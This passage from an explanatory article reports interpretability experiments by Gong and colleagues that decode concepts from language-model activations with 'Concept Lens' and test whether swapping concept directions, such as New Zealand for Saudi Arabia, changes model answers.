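| Gemma-3-12B | 87.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.9 | 10.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 68.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.5 | 3.9 |

The test covers only 98 to 204 pairs per model, because Gong and colleagues kept the pairs for which the first stage had found both concepts. For these pairs, the ranking clearly depends on the activation. But the activation could have improved the ranking by carrying the topic or words such as "gravity" and "light", which are more closely related to a black hole than to the partner's concept.

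The exact concept was much harder to identify. It ranked first among up to 50 candidates for only 5% to 13% of prompts, while a random choice among 50 would be correct 2% of the time. Some candidates ranked above it may be other names for the same concept, but the results are consistent with an activation that holds the general subject better than the precise idea.

Two selected examples suggest that the content can be more specific. A model answered "Noor is the youngest" to two similar problems, one of which contained a contradiction. Concept Lens gave "contradiction between the statements" for the faulty problem and "youngest person" for the sound one. In another pair of texts, the same phrase was sincere in one and sarcastic in the other. "Humour or irony" ranked third for the sarcastic use and 4,930th for the sincere one. The phrase itself can't explain that gap, though differences in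 the surrounding text might.

Gong and colleagues also tested whether the concepts affected the answers. Without changing the prompt, they removed the right concept's direction from the activation and added its partner's. For example, a question about a country's capital might describe New Zealand without naming it, and the experimenters would replace that concept with Saudi Arabia. If the added vector only promoted its own words, "Saudi" should become more likely, but the answer that follows from the concept is "Riyadh".

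In the experiment, the partner's answer entered the model's top ten in 28% to 61% of trials, compared with 2% to 5% for random directions. In 16% to 59% of trials, the original answer also dropped out of the top ten. Removing the old concept without adding a new one rarely brought up the partner's answer, so the added direction must carry information about that answer.

This is better evidence than the couplet experiment because the inserted concept and the expected answer are different words. Association could still explain part of the result, since "Saudi Arabia" might make "Riyadh" more likely in almost any context, as koalas made "eucalyptus leaves" more likely for GPT-4o. Experimenters could check this by adding the same vector to a prompt that asks for a country's currency. If the answer changed to "riyal", the model would be combining the inserted concept with the question, which a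 fixed boost to "Riyadh" could not explain.
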